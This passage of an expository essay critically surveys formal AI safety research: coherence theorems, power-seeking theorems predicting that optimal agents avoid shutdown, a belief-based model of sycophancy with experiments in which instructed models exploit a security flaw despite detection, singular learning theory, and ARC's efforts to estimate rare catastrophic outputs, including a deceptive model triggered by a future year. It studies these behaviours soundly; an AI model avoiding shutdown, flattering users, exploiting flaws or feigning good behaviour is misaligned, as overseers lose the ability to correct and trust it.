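Completeness rules out one of the two ways an agent can lack a preference between options, though it looks harmless because an agent that has to choose will choose something. An agent that is *indifferent* between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Thornley contrasts this with someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, who may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with an extra dollar. That person has a *preferential gap*, which is the kind completeness rules out.

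The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone but can't rank the album against either. No utility function fits these preferences. Since the agent has no preference between the album and either option, the album would need the same utility as both, but the egg with a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone.

A trader can now try to exploit the gap.

| | Agent that ignores its past | Agent that follows Thornley's rule |
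|---|---|---|
| Starts with | A | A |
| Trader offers B for A | May accept | May accept |
| Trader offers A-minus for B | May accept, and has lost a dollar | Refuses, and keeps B |

Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The second agent gave up A, so it won't take A-minus. Refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards, because it never preferred A-minus to B. It avoids the loss even though its preferences are still incomplete, so an agent can avoid such losses without becoming a utility maximizer.

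Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out its later choices before making earlier ones. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still lose out, but the loss can be attributed to its ignorance instead of its preferences.

In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so a gap in the argument for completeness weakens the case for those axioms too.

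### What the critics of the objection say

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every move from one situation to another, and nobody can profit by leading it through a series of moves back to where it started. If it would pay $2 to go from Paris to Rome and $1 to go from Rome to Oslo, it must demand at least $3 to go back to Paris. Shah considered this a theorem about agents that avoid exploitation, so he thought it was wrong to say that no such theorems exist.

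He also pointed out that his theorem assumes the agent has a price for every move, which amounts to assuming completeness, and that these prices don't change over time. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it only rules out circular preferences, and that an agent can satisfy it without maximizing expected utility. Shah then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found that sense odd. He thought that any English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, and that he had made essentially the same objection years earlier.

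Anyone who predicts that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences needs a reason to expect it, and Thornley has removed the usual one. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* wanted a more compelling argument against completeness, and against other ways to construct money pumps, but that puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. People have kept looking for other reasons to expect complete preferences, and LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, a list of posts on the subject, includes a later toy theorem by johnswentworth and David Lorell.

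Training might supply a better reason than trading does. Developers often train a system on numerical scores, and any two scores are comparable, so training may well close gaps that money pumps would leave open. But this is a claim about training, which researchers could test by finding two tasks that a model chooses about equally often and making one of them slightly better. An indifferent model should then choose the improved task nearly every time, while a model with a gap should keep choosing both. Since models choose somewhat at random, researchers would need to try improvements of several sizes to tell a gap from noise.

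Even a machine with complete preferences might not be dangerous. Any behaviour can be described as maximizing utility if we assign utility 1 to the exact history in which the machine behaves that way and 0 to every other history, so even a robot that only twitches counts as a perfect maximizer. Stigler saw the same problem in saying that people always do what they wanted to do. Predicting that a machine will gather resources also requires knowing that its utility depends on things that resources help it get.

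Shah concluded that coherence theorems alone can't show that AI is dangerous, and that one also has to argue that AI systems will pursue goals. He thought plausible arguments for this existed, and Thornley agreed that coherence isn't enough. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether people had described the mathematics carelessly. Careless description is still a serious problem, because readers who trusted the word "theorem" had no reason to look for the completeness assumption.

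### Why more options are more often best

A second line of work assumes agents that do maximize something and studies what most of them would do. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) that for most goals it is best to keep options open.

A *Markov decision process* models the world as a set of states, where the agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one. A reward function gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

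Suppose a robot can go left to shutdown or right to a hallway with three rooms. It stays permanently in whichever of these four end states it enters. Its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way make no difference. If someone draws the four end states' rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest. Three of the four are on the right, so an optimal robot goes right for three-quarters of reward functions. With 999 rooms, it would go right for 99.9 percent of them.

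The paper defines *power* roughly as the reward an optimal agent can expect from a state onwards, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, because only one reward is available there. The power of the hallway is 3/4, because the robot can choose the highest of three such rewards, which is 3/4 on average. Going right therefore counts as seeking power in this sense, even though the robot doesn't desire power itself.

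The published theorem doesn't need the rewards to be independent. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of them put the 10 on shutdown and 18 put it on a room. Turner and colleagues proved for a wide class of environments that at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of end states as favour the smaller. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single end state, so the researchers concluded that optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even if they have little in common with the game's usual score.

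The action that leads to more power isn't always the one that is more often best. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an example, and a building with three rooms produces the same numbers. A door to the north leads to a lounge, which connects to one room and to a corridor with the other two. A door to the northeast leads straight to the corridor. The lounge gives access to all three rooms and has a power of 3/4, against 2/3 for the corridor. But an agent that wants to reach the best room quickly goes north only if that room is the one off the lounge, which happens a third of the time.

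### Who draws the rewards?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes such theorems as attempts to formalize the fear that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. The theorems support that fear only if we assume that a trained system resembles an optimal agent whose reward function someone chose without favouring any outcome.

Developers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" counts every arrangement of rewards equally, although some are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose the robot's designers try to make shutdown the best end state and succeed 95 percent of the time, and that the rewards are random otherwise. The robot then moves to the right less than 4 percent of the time. The theorem is still true, but it now applies only to the designers'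 mistakes. It is a good reason to fear those mistakes, because most of them would push the robot to the right.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the end states. If the model distinguishes nine kinds of shutdown, say by where the robot was standing at the time, there are nine end states on the left and three on the right. The left branch is now larger and holds the best end state with probability 3/4. Counting the kinds of fact that a theory explains had the same weakness.

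The assumption of optimality is a separate problem. The agent that learned to run right was not optimal, because an optimal policy would have gone to the coin wherever it was. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that their proofs cover only finite environments in which the agent can see everything relevant. They expected their main conclusions to extend further but had not proved it.

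### Replacing optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument does not require optimality. They considered any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. A procedure is *retargetable* from outcome set A to outcome set B if rearranging the setting can redirect its choice from A to B. More exactly, every setting that makes it choose from A must have n different rearrangements that make it choose from B, and two different starting settings must never lead to the same rearrangement.

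The proof works by counting. Each arrangement that leads to A has n partners of its own that lead to B, so at least n times as many arrangements lead to B. At the robot's fork, six arrangements put the 10 on shutdown. Swapping that 10 with the number on each of the three rooms in turn produces 18 different arrangements in which the robot goes right. A robot that goes left whatever its reward function isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

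This is an improvement, and it shows which property to look for. The paper illustrates it with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player explores rooms and collects treasure. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it to another. A different algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms, where there is a sword, but stay in the first room because a key there earns more. Swapping the two rewards would send it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since people value them for being able to learn many tasks.

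However, the prediction depends on whether the rearrangement applies to actions or to final outcomes. Suppose that going down a ladder is the only one of five possible first actions that keeps the player alive. If the setting assigns a reward to each action, the player dies under most settings, because four of the five actions lead to death. If it assigns a reward to each final outcome, the player survives under most settings, because far more outcomes can be reached by living. Turner and Tadepalli point this out themselves, and consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful. The same theorem therefore supports opposite predictions, and we can't tell which one applies without knowing the actual training process.

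The paper lists other limits. The results aren't worrying if the AI system's goals match human interests, or if its decisions aren't retargetable at all, and they don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. A footnote adds that the paper uses "reward function" loosely. Turner had argued that training doesn't necessarily produce a network that tries to get reward. Rewards change the network during training, and what it pursues afterwards depends on how those changes generalize. The paper also suggests that different reward functions would give a trained system correspondingly different goals, but it labels this as speculation.

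Turner later wrote that a critic had been right to tell him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about agents that plan towards goals they represent internally, not about the best policy for a reward function.

To justify the result again for today's systems, researchers would therefore have to find out what redirects them. People mostly redirect a language-model agent by giving it different instructions, so researchers could collect instructions that people really give, run an agent on each, interrupt it halfway and count how often it tries to carry on. They would no longer have to assume that all goals are equally likely, but they would be measuring only one system, and would use the theorem only to decide what to count.

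### Learners that can't represent the truth

Both of these arguments assume that agents understand their situation. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer concept from economics, *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, that drops this assumption. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced it in 2016 for people who learn from experience but can't represent the world correctly. Such a person picks whichever of their possible beliefs best fits what they have seen, then does what is best according to that belief. They are in equilibrium when acting on the belief produces evidence for it.

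Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, apply this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an AI system can agree with the user or correct them. Agreeing earns a reward with probability a, and correcting earns one with probability c. But the system can hold only beliefs of a very simple kind, in which agreeing earns a reward with some probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. It can't conceive that both might usually pay off. If it agrees a fraction s of the time, the belief that best fits its experience is

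θ = s × a + (1 − s)(1 − c),

and it agrees whenever θ is greater than 1/2.

Suppose agreeing is rewarded 60 percent of the time and correcting 90 percent. A system that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6 and infers that correcting would be rewarded only 40 percent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A system that always corrects learns that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both habits are stable, although correcting is rewarded much more often.

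| Chance of reward | System with one number | System that knows both chances |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above 1/2, correcting below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Agreeing below 1/2, correcting above | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 1/2 | Can get stuck on either | Does whichever pays better |
| Both below 1/2 | Keeps switching | Does whichever pays better |

In this model, a system is certain to end up honest only if it is usually rewarded for honesty and usually not rewarded for flattery, so rewarding honesty more than flattery isn't enough to guarantee honesty.

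The proof is correct, but the result depends heavily on the system's belief that the two chances add up to 1. If it believed they added up to 1.2, the dividing line would move from 0.5 to 0.6, and agreeing 60 percent of the time for a reward would no longer be a clear trap. If it could learn each chance separately and tried both answers often enough, the trap would disappear. Xu and colleagues present their simple model as representative of many ways to misunderstand human preferences, but they don't derive the others.

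The trap also depends on how people give feedback. In a common method of training language models, a person sees two answers and chooses the better one. If one answer agrees with the person and the other corrects them, exactly one wins each time, so their chances of winning do add up to 1. The system's belief then has the right form, and it learns to be honest whenever people prefer honesty more than half the time. The trap therefore requires feedback that scores each answer separately, and someone would have to check whether any particular sycophantic model was trained that way.

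Xu and colleagues extend the result to *hallucination*, in which a system confidently states something false. They replace "agreeing" with "fluent but false" and "correcting" with "true", keep all the equations, and call sycophancy and hallucination formally isomorphic. This is derivational unification, like that between a spring and an electric circuit. It doesn't show that the two failures have the same cause in a neural network, and the experiment Xu and colleagues describe tests only sycophancy.

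### Thirty thousand trials

They tested the theory on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in more than 30,000 trials. They didn't train the models, but each one played fifty rounds and could see what had happened in the last ten. A user would say something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to answer AGREE or CORRECT. Its instructions were to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to look at the history to see what earned it.

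The results broadly matched the table. Models corrected the user when correcting usually scored and agreeing usually didn't. When both answers usually scored, some runs settled on agreement and others on correction. When neither usually scored, the models switched back and forth between the two.

But a much simpler rule would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a model repeats its last answer if that answer scored and switches if it didn't. When each answer scores 20 percent of the time, the model switches in 80 percent of rounds. When each scores 90 percent of the time, it switches in 10 percent, and long runs of either answer are common. When correcting scores 90 percent of the time and agreeing 10 percent, it corrects the user in nine rounds out of ten. This rule involves no beliefs about users. Humphreys's warning about models that match the data applies here too.

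Xu and colleagues write that their results definitively rule out standard equilibrium models. The standard agent in their comparison starts with the true chances of a reward, which no model could learn in ten rounds. An agent with no misconceptions could also get stuck agreeing if agreement brought high rewards and the agent rarely tried anything else.

A sharper test would separate these explanations by showing a model 20 past rounds. In the first 17 it agreed with the user and scored 11 times, and in the last three it corrected the user and scored every time. A system that can hold only one number should agree, because 11 rounds count in favour of agreeing and 9 count against. A system that tracks the results of agreeing and correcting separately should correct the user, and so should one that repeats whatever scored last.

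### Instructions as beliefs

In a second experiment, the models played a security game. Reporting a flaw always earned 10 points. Exploiting it earned 100 if the model got away with it and lost 100 if security detected it. Exploiting therefore earns more on average only if the chance of detection is below 45 percent. The theory predicts that a system whose estimate of that chance cannot reach 45 percent will always exploit the flaw, however often it is caught, and that a system whose estimate cannot fall below 45 percent will never exploit it.

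Xu and colleagues wrote these limits on belief into the models' instructions. They told one version of each model that the risk was less than 10 percent and that it rarely changed its mind, even after failures. This version kept exploiting the flaw nearly every time, even when security always detected it. They told another version that the risk was above 90 percent and that safety came first, and it hardly ever exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk. A third version, told to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 percent, exploited the flaw less often as the real risk rose.

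This shows that the models followed their instructions even when doing so lost them points. It is weak evidence that misaligned models deceive people because of built-in beliefs about risk, since the experimenters supplied the beliefs. To support that claim, researchers would have to measure the risk estimate of a model that nobody had told what to believe, and show that the estimate stays the same when the evidence changes.

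The paper also recommends "Subjective Model Engineering", which means building AI systems that cannot hold the beliefs that would justify bad behaviour. A system might contain a separate risk assessor that can't report a chance of detection below some minimum. But the minimum that works depends on the stakes. In the security game, 50 percent is enough. If success were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, exploiting the flaw would be the better choice at any risk below 90 percent, and the same system would exploit it. The designers would therefore need to know in advance the stakes of every situation the system will face.

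Xu and colleagues try to justify one of their idealizations for language models. The theory concerns a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and they cite research suggesting that language models do something similar when given a series of examples. This supports applying the theory to a model's behavior within a conversation. But sycophancy comes largely from training, which has no obvious step in which the network forms a belief and then acts on it.

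Levine treats this as an open mathematical problem. He thinks safety depends on an AI system's beliefs as well as its goals, because a drone with the goal of delivering a pizza will still put it down in traffic if its map labels a highway as the address. He wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough that researchers could measure both in a real system, or show that it has neither. With such definitions, researchers could look inside a sycophantic model for something that works like θ, and check whether it can represent a user who likes both agreement and the truth.

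## Mathematical theories of trained networks

The agent that learned to run right could equally well have learned to reach the coin, since both rules fit its training perfectly. *Singular learning theory* offers a way to work out which of two such rules a learner will favour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it from around 2000 by bringing algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, into Bayesian statistics. Neural networks were among the models he wanted to explain, so there was more reason to apply his theory to them than to apply theorems about ideal agents.

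### Many settings for one function

A network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and different settings of them often compute the same function. The network f(x) = abx computes 6x whether a is 2 and b is 3 or a is 1 and b is 6. Larger networks have much more freedom of this kind. Many use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling every parameter that feeds into such a unit and halving every parameter that multiplies its output leaves the network's function unchanged. If the parameters that multiply the unit's output are all zero, the parameters that feed into it can take any values.

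Textbook statistics mostly deals with *regular* models, in which one setting is best and the error rises in every direction away from it, as in a bowl. With two parameters, the error might be a² + b². If the right answer is always zero, the tiny network is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so its best settings form a cross instead of a single point. Its average squared error is a²b² if the average squared input is 1.

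The difference shows in how much room the nearly best settings take up. These are their areas within the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1:

| Error below | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

When the permitted error falls to a hundredth, the first area also falls to a hundredth, but the second falls only to about a seventh. The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures how fast this happens. For a small permitted error ε, the volume of nearly best settings is roughly

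V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is usually 1 but can be larger where sets of best settings cross. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so the bowl has λ = 1. The cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

A Bayesian learner begins with some weight on every setting and shifts it towards those that fit the data. Watanabe proved that, with n data points, the learner in effect charges each model a cost of about

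n × average loss + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

and favours the model with the lowest cost. With a million data points, the leading penalty for complexity, λ log n, is about 13.8 for the bowl and 6.9 for the cross. The last term then takes about 2.6 off the penalty for the cross. Both models have two parameters, so anyone who measured complexity by counting parameters would have charged them the same.

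### How many counterexamples are enough

The formula could be used to predict whether a learner will follow the rule "go right" or "reach the coin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "go right" has a learning coefficient of 20 and "reach the coin" has one of 30. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both rules have zero loss, and a Bayesian learner will go right because that rule has the lower coefficient.

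Now suppose that the designers move the coin in one level out of every 10,000, and that each of these levels adds 2 units to the wrong rule's loss. With 100,000 levels, the wrong rule has 20 units of added loss on the data, but its complexity penalty is 115 units lower, so the learner still selects it. With a million levels, the added loss is 200 units and the complexity penalty is only 138 units lower. The learner switches to the coin at about 670,000 levels, even though the mix of levels stays the same.

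Alignment researchers hope for a mathematical account of how patterns in the training data shape the structure inside a model. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, argues that they need one because two networks can do equally well in training but reach their answers in different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. With such an account, developers could calculate how many counterexamples to include in the training data, where they now have to guess.

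The rule favoured under the theory need not be a good one. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that the theory does not explain why the functions that take up the most room in a network should also generalize well. In the coin example, the rule with more room is the wrong one. The theory could be used there to warn that a network may learn that rule, provided someone can determine the two coefficients and real networks learn as Bayesian learners do.

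### Gradient descent takes one path

Watanabe's theorem concerns a learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from one setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error.

Gradient descent and Bayesian learning can favour different settings even when the error is as simple as a²b², which is zero on the cross formed by the lines a = 0 and b = 0. If gradient descent starts at a = 2 and b = 1 and takes very small steps, a² − b² stays at 3, so training stops at a ≈ 1.73 and b = 0. It doesn't move along the cross from there because the gradient is zero. A Bayesian learner with plenty of data gives far more weight to settings near the centre of the cross. On the line b = 0, it gives a short stretch near a = 0.1 about ten times the weight of an equally long stretch near a = 1.

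In this example, it makes no difference whether volume affects where training ends up, because every point on the cross computes the same function. In a large network, it may matter, because networks from two regions with equally low loss may respond differently to new inputs. The noise in real training might plausibly push a network towards regions with more volume, but Watanabe's proof doesn't cover this. Bradley and Thébault would ask for new reasons to use the theory here, and researchers have mostly looked for them in experiments.

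### Measuring the coefficient in real networks

Nobody can map all the settings of a large network, so Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a *local* learning coefficient in 2023, which describes only the surroundings of the setting that training reached. A computer takes a random walk from that setting, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the start. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss on the walk − loss at the start).

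With a million data points and an average rise in loss of 0.001, the estimate is about 72. In a roomy region, the walk can move around without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. Lau's team tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates came close to the true values, which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already worked out.

Experimenters then used the estimate to follow training. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that store concepts as the corners of polygons, like the pentagon in the discussion of compressed sensing. As training moved from one arrangement to the next, the loss fell and the coefficient rose, much as a Bayesian learner would accept more complexity for a better fit as its data grew. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024) also found stages in the training of a small language model. Changes in the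 coefficient coincided with changes in what the model could do, such as learning to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. They rightly called this suggestive evidence, since the timing doesn't show that the geometry caused the new ability. The coefficient also fell during some stages, so complexity doesn't always increase during training.

Work on language models has since moved from observing training towards steering it. In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues reported that Pythia language models with higher estimates of the coefficient were generally harder to compress, as one would expect if it measures complexity. Garrett Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated how each part of a small model would respond if its training data shifted slightly, for example towards legal text or computer code. The responses distinguished the parts that copy earlier patterns from those that store common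 phrases.

George Wang and Daniel Murfet (2026) studied the case closest to the coin problem, a bracket-balancing task that several algorithms solve perfectly in training. By changing the training data as the theory suggested, they could choose which algorithm a small model learned. This is good evidence that the mathematics can guide training. However, they knew the rival algorithms beforehand, and nobody has a list of the rules that a large language model might have learned instead of honesty.

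The measurements have weaknesses too. If the random walk finds settings with a lower loss than the starting point, the estimate can be negative, which a true learning coefficient can't be. The estimate can also depend on the step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) pointed out that the usual guarantees for such walks rest on assumptions that probably fail in the landscapes that singular learning theory describes. They compared several kinds of walk and found that one recovered the local geometry best, but they had no proof that it would do so in general. AISI still lists as an open problem whether the coefficient can predict when a model's honesty will change.

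### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organization, aims instead to use a network's weights, its main parameters, to calculate how often the network will do something terrible, without waiting for it to happen in a test.

Sampling is poor at detecting rare failures. If a system fails once in ten million uses, a million random tests have about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the harder case of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

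A single ReLU unit shows how calculation can replace sampling. If its input follows the standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average with a typical error of 1 percent would take about 21,000 random inputs. In a wide random network, each unit adds up the outputs of many others, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve, and a mean and a variance describe it fairly well. Higher-order *cumulants* correct this description, and the third, for example, measures how lopsided the curve is. ARC's method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output.

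In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs, which are plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. They proved that, to estimate the expected output of a network n units wide with an average squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best method takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem requires the permitted error to be small enough, and it holds on average over networks with random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network.

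They tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide and compared its estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. For the same amount of computing, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error on networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth on networks with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a switch that turned on only when its input exceeded 3. Their method estimated probabilities as low as one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. It used about as much computing as drawing 5,695 samples, which would usually include no events that rare.

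But this kind of calculation depends on describing the curve correctly, especially far from its centre. Suppose a network's output follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a calculated standard deviation of 1, and an output above 5.2 causes a disaster. The calculated chance of disaster is about one in ten million, but if the true standard deviation is 1.1, the true chance is more than eleven times as high. A tester who saw no disaster in a million samples wouldn't know the chance either, but would know that a million samples are too few to determine it.

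### Trouble with depth

In 2026 ARC and the competition company AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates on random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The first main phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase the organizers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

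The organizers announced their reason for changing the networks' shape, and the new shape isn't unrealistic, though the change looks like fitting the problem to the method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method grows with the ratio of depth to width, raised to the order of the highest cumulant. The ratio was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second, so with third-order cumulants the limit on the error should fall by a factor of 512. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1/128, but its weights were not random and it was not a plain MLP.

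*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's digest of the published entries, gives a reason for the failure. Small errors in the estimated averages neither grow nor fade from layer to layer, so they add up over 32 layers. One contestant measured a 46-fold gain from ARC's third-order method at four layers, but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32, where the method also became unstable. Another found that multiplying a different method's estimates by about 0.992 made them as accurate as the third-order method's, with one five-hundredth of the computation. Nobody had derived that number from theory. The digest covers only contestants who explained their methods, which excludes those at the top of the public leaderboard.

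### From random networks to trained ones

The theorem is therefore some way from a system that people use:

| What the theorem covers | What a deployed language model has |
|---|---|
| Independent random weights | Weights that training has shaped |
| A fixed depth and ever greater width | A fixed width and many layers |
| Smooth polynomial units (the tests used ReLU) | Several kinds of unit, and attention between words |
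| Inputs from a bell curve | Text from people, websites and other programs |
| The average of a simple output | The chance of a catastrophic action |

Training is the hardest difference to deal with. Michael Winer explained why in a June 2026 overview for ARC, using a problem about whole numbers. Each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. Winer instead assumes that the unchecked scores average zero, so his estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

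Winer calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. The mechanistic answer is better here because the Riemann hypothesis implies that the scores balance about as well as coin tosses would. But if the scores had a hidden bias, the 1,000 checked numbers might reveal it, and Winer's estimator would ignore it. Someone would have to explain the bias and add that explanation to the estimator as what he calls advice.

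Training fills a network with such biases. ARC plans to watch training, record each new structure as it forms and turn the record into advice. Developers would then train the network further until its estimated chance of catastrophe was acceptably low. ARC may need to watch training because most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what the program does. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

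The first tests on trained networks are sobering. In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. Methods based on the models' internal activity beat plain sampling, but sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still. Wilson Wu's team also used its own estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random.

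### "Barack" and "Obama"

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. ARC recommended his critique to its readers. In the main post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi asks what counts as an explanation when a network has learned from the world. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do. Explaining why people do would require American political history, which isn't in the network, so an explanation has to accept some regularities as brute facts. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation can't reveal that a model is only pretending.

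He also worried that searching for the best explanation could take too much effort. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has never connected the two, the search might use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravitation and never find the deception.

An ARC researcher first answered that the group could settle these questions once it had a formal notion of explanation. After more thought, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid brute facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

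In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply, saying that ARC now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. If a chess program wins much less often after losing its queen, for example, ARC should be able to calculate the drop more accurately than it could by playing a few games. ARC treats only facts about the outside world as brute facts, which it accepts without explanation, and it prefers the simplest ones that suffice. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to accept, but "this model always behaves nicely" has to be explained because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

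This draws a clearer line than Matolcsi had, and it leaves ARC less room to explain away failure, since failing on a chess program would count against the whole approach. It only partly answers his worry about effort, because the researcher concedes that somebody must still decide which facts about the world to include, and suggests including those that help predict the model's training loss. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

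In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the organization's returning executive director, gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He describes two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at less than even odds. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

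### What the experiments changed

In singular learning theory, experiments changed what researchers measure. Watanabe's learning coefficient described a whole model, so researchers had to define a local version to study a single trained network. They found that this local coefficient could fall as well as rise during training, so they could no longer assume that a network steadily becomes more accurate and less simple. They also began measuring how particular parts of a network respond to particular data, which is closer to what alignment researchers want to know.

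At ARC, theory guided the experiments at first. Wu and colleagues learned from an analysis of errors that they had to treat separately the combinations in which the same unit appears more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, they confirmed the analysis's prediction that the error would stop shrinking as networks got wider. The contest then made depth the pressing problem and produced the unexplained factor of 0.992. Experiments have therefore given ARC new mathematical problems, but almost all of them concern random networks.

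The two programs also got their domain knowledge from different people. Researchers could use the geometry to detect that something had changed in a language model, but they knew what to look for because others had already studied the insides of such models and found the parts that copy earlier patterns. Random networks have no such parts, so ARC has needed less of this help. Winer says that ARC can give separate pieces of the problem to academics who each understand their own class of functions. This makes ARC's question very portable, and it works because studying random functions doesn't require expertise in what training does to networks. ARC will need that expertise when it turns to trained networks. Its sharpest critic so far has been one of its own former theorists.
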